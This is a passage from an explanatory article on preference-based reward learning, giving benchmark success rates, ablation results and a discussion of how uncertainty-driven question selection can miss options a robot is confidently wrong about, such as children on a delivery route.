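| MRN, an earlier method | 61.6% | 38.1% | 7.5% |
| RUNE, an earlier method | 60.8% | 35.9% | 4.6% |

Nabail and colleagues then switched off one part at a time. Average success fell from 76.1% to 69.3% without the optimistic choice of questions, but only to 75.5% without the bonus for uncertainty about the reward. In these tasks, uncertainty about the reward was more useful for deciding what to ask than for deciding what to try. This comparison uses five training runs per version, and the results varied widely between tasks.

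In a simulator, a robot can safely try behaviour whose reward is uncertain, because a dropped hammer hurts nobody. On a real street, it would make more sense to show people a planned route or a simulated recording, ask them about it, and send the robot only where they approve.

### Questions that never come up

All these methods rely on uncertainty in the system's own estimates, so they miss options about which the system is confidently wrong. If the delivery robot's engineers leave out children, for example, the robot gives C a 99.8% chance of winning a vote against A. The expected information gain from asking about A and C then falls from 0.67 bits to 0.0016 bits. That is less than a quarter of the expected gain from asking about A and B again, so a robot that chooses the most informative question would ask about A and B instead.

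Ensembles have the same gap where their members share an error. For the reward models that all overrated lists, this agreement would have given little reason to ask people about lists. PreferenceEKF could even create such a gap. If its first comparisons covered only routes A and B, the weight on children would not change during the initial training, so it would not be among the directions the method later tracks. The robot would then treat that weight as known, even though its engineers had recorded children as a feature. Zhou and Biyik also tried random directions, which would probably include that weight. With enough random directions, the method worked as well as it had with the original ones, or better.

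Drawing some questions at random would give neglected options a chance of being judged, but a small one if they are rare. An option that makes up one in a thousand of the available recordings has about an 11% chance of appearing among the 120 clips shown in 60 random questions. People can also object without being asked. Someone who sees the robot heading for the playground can tell it to take route A, which helps if the robot obeys orders that do not fit its model.
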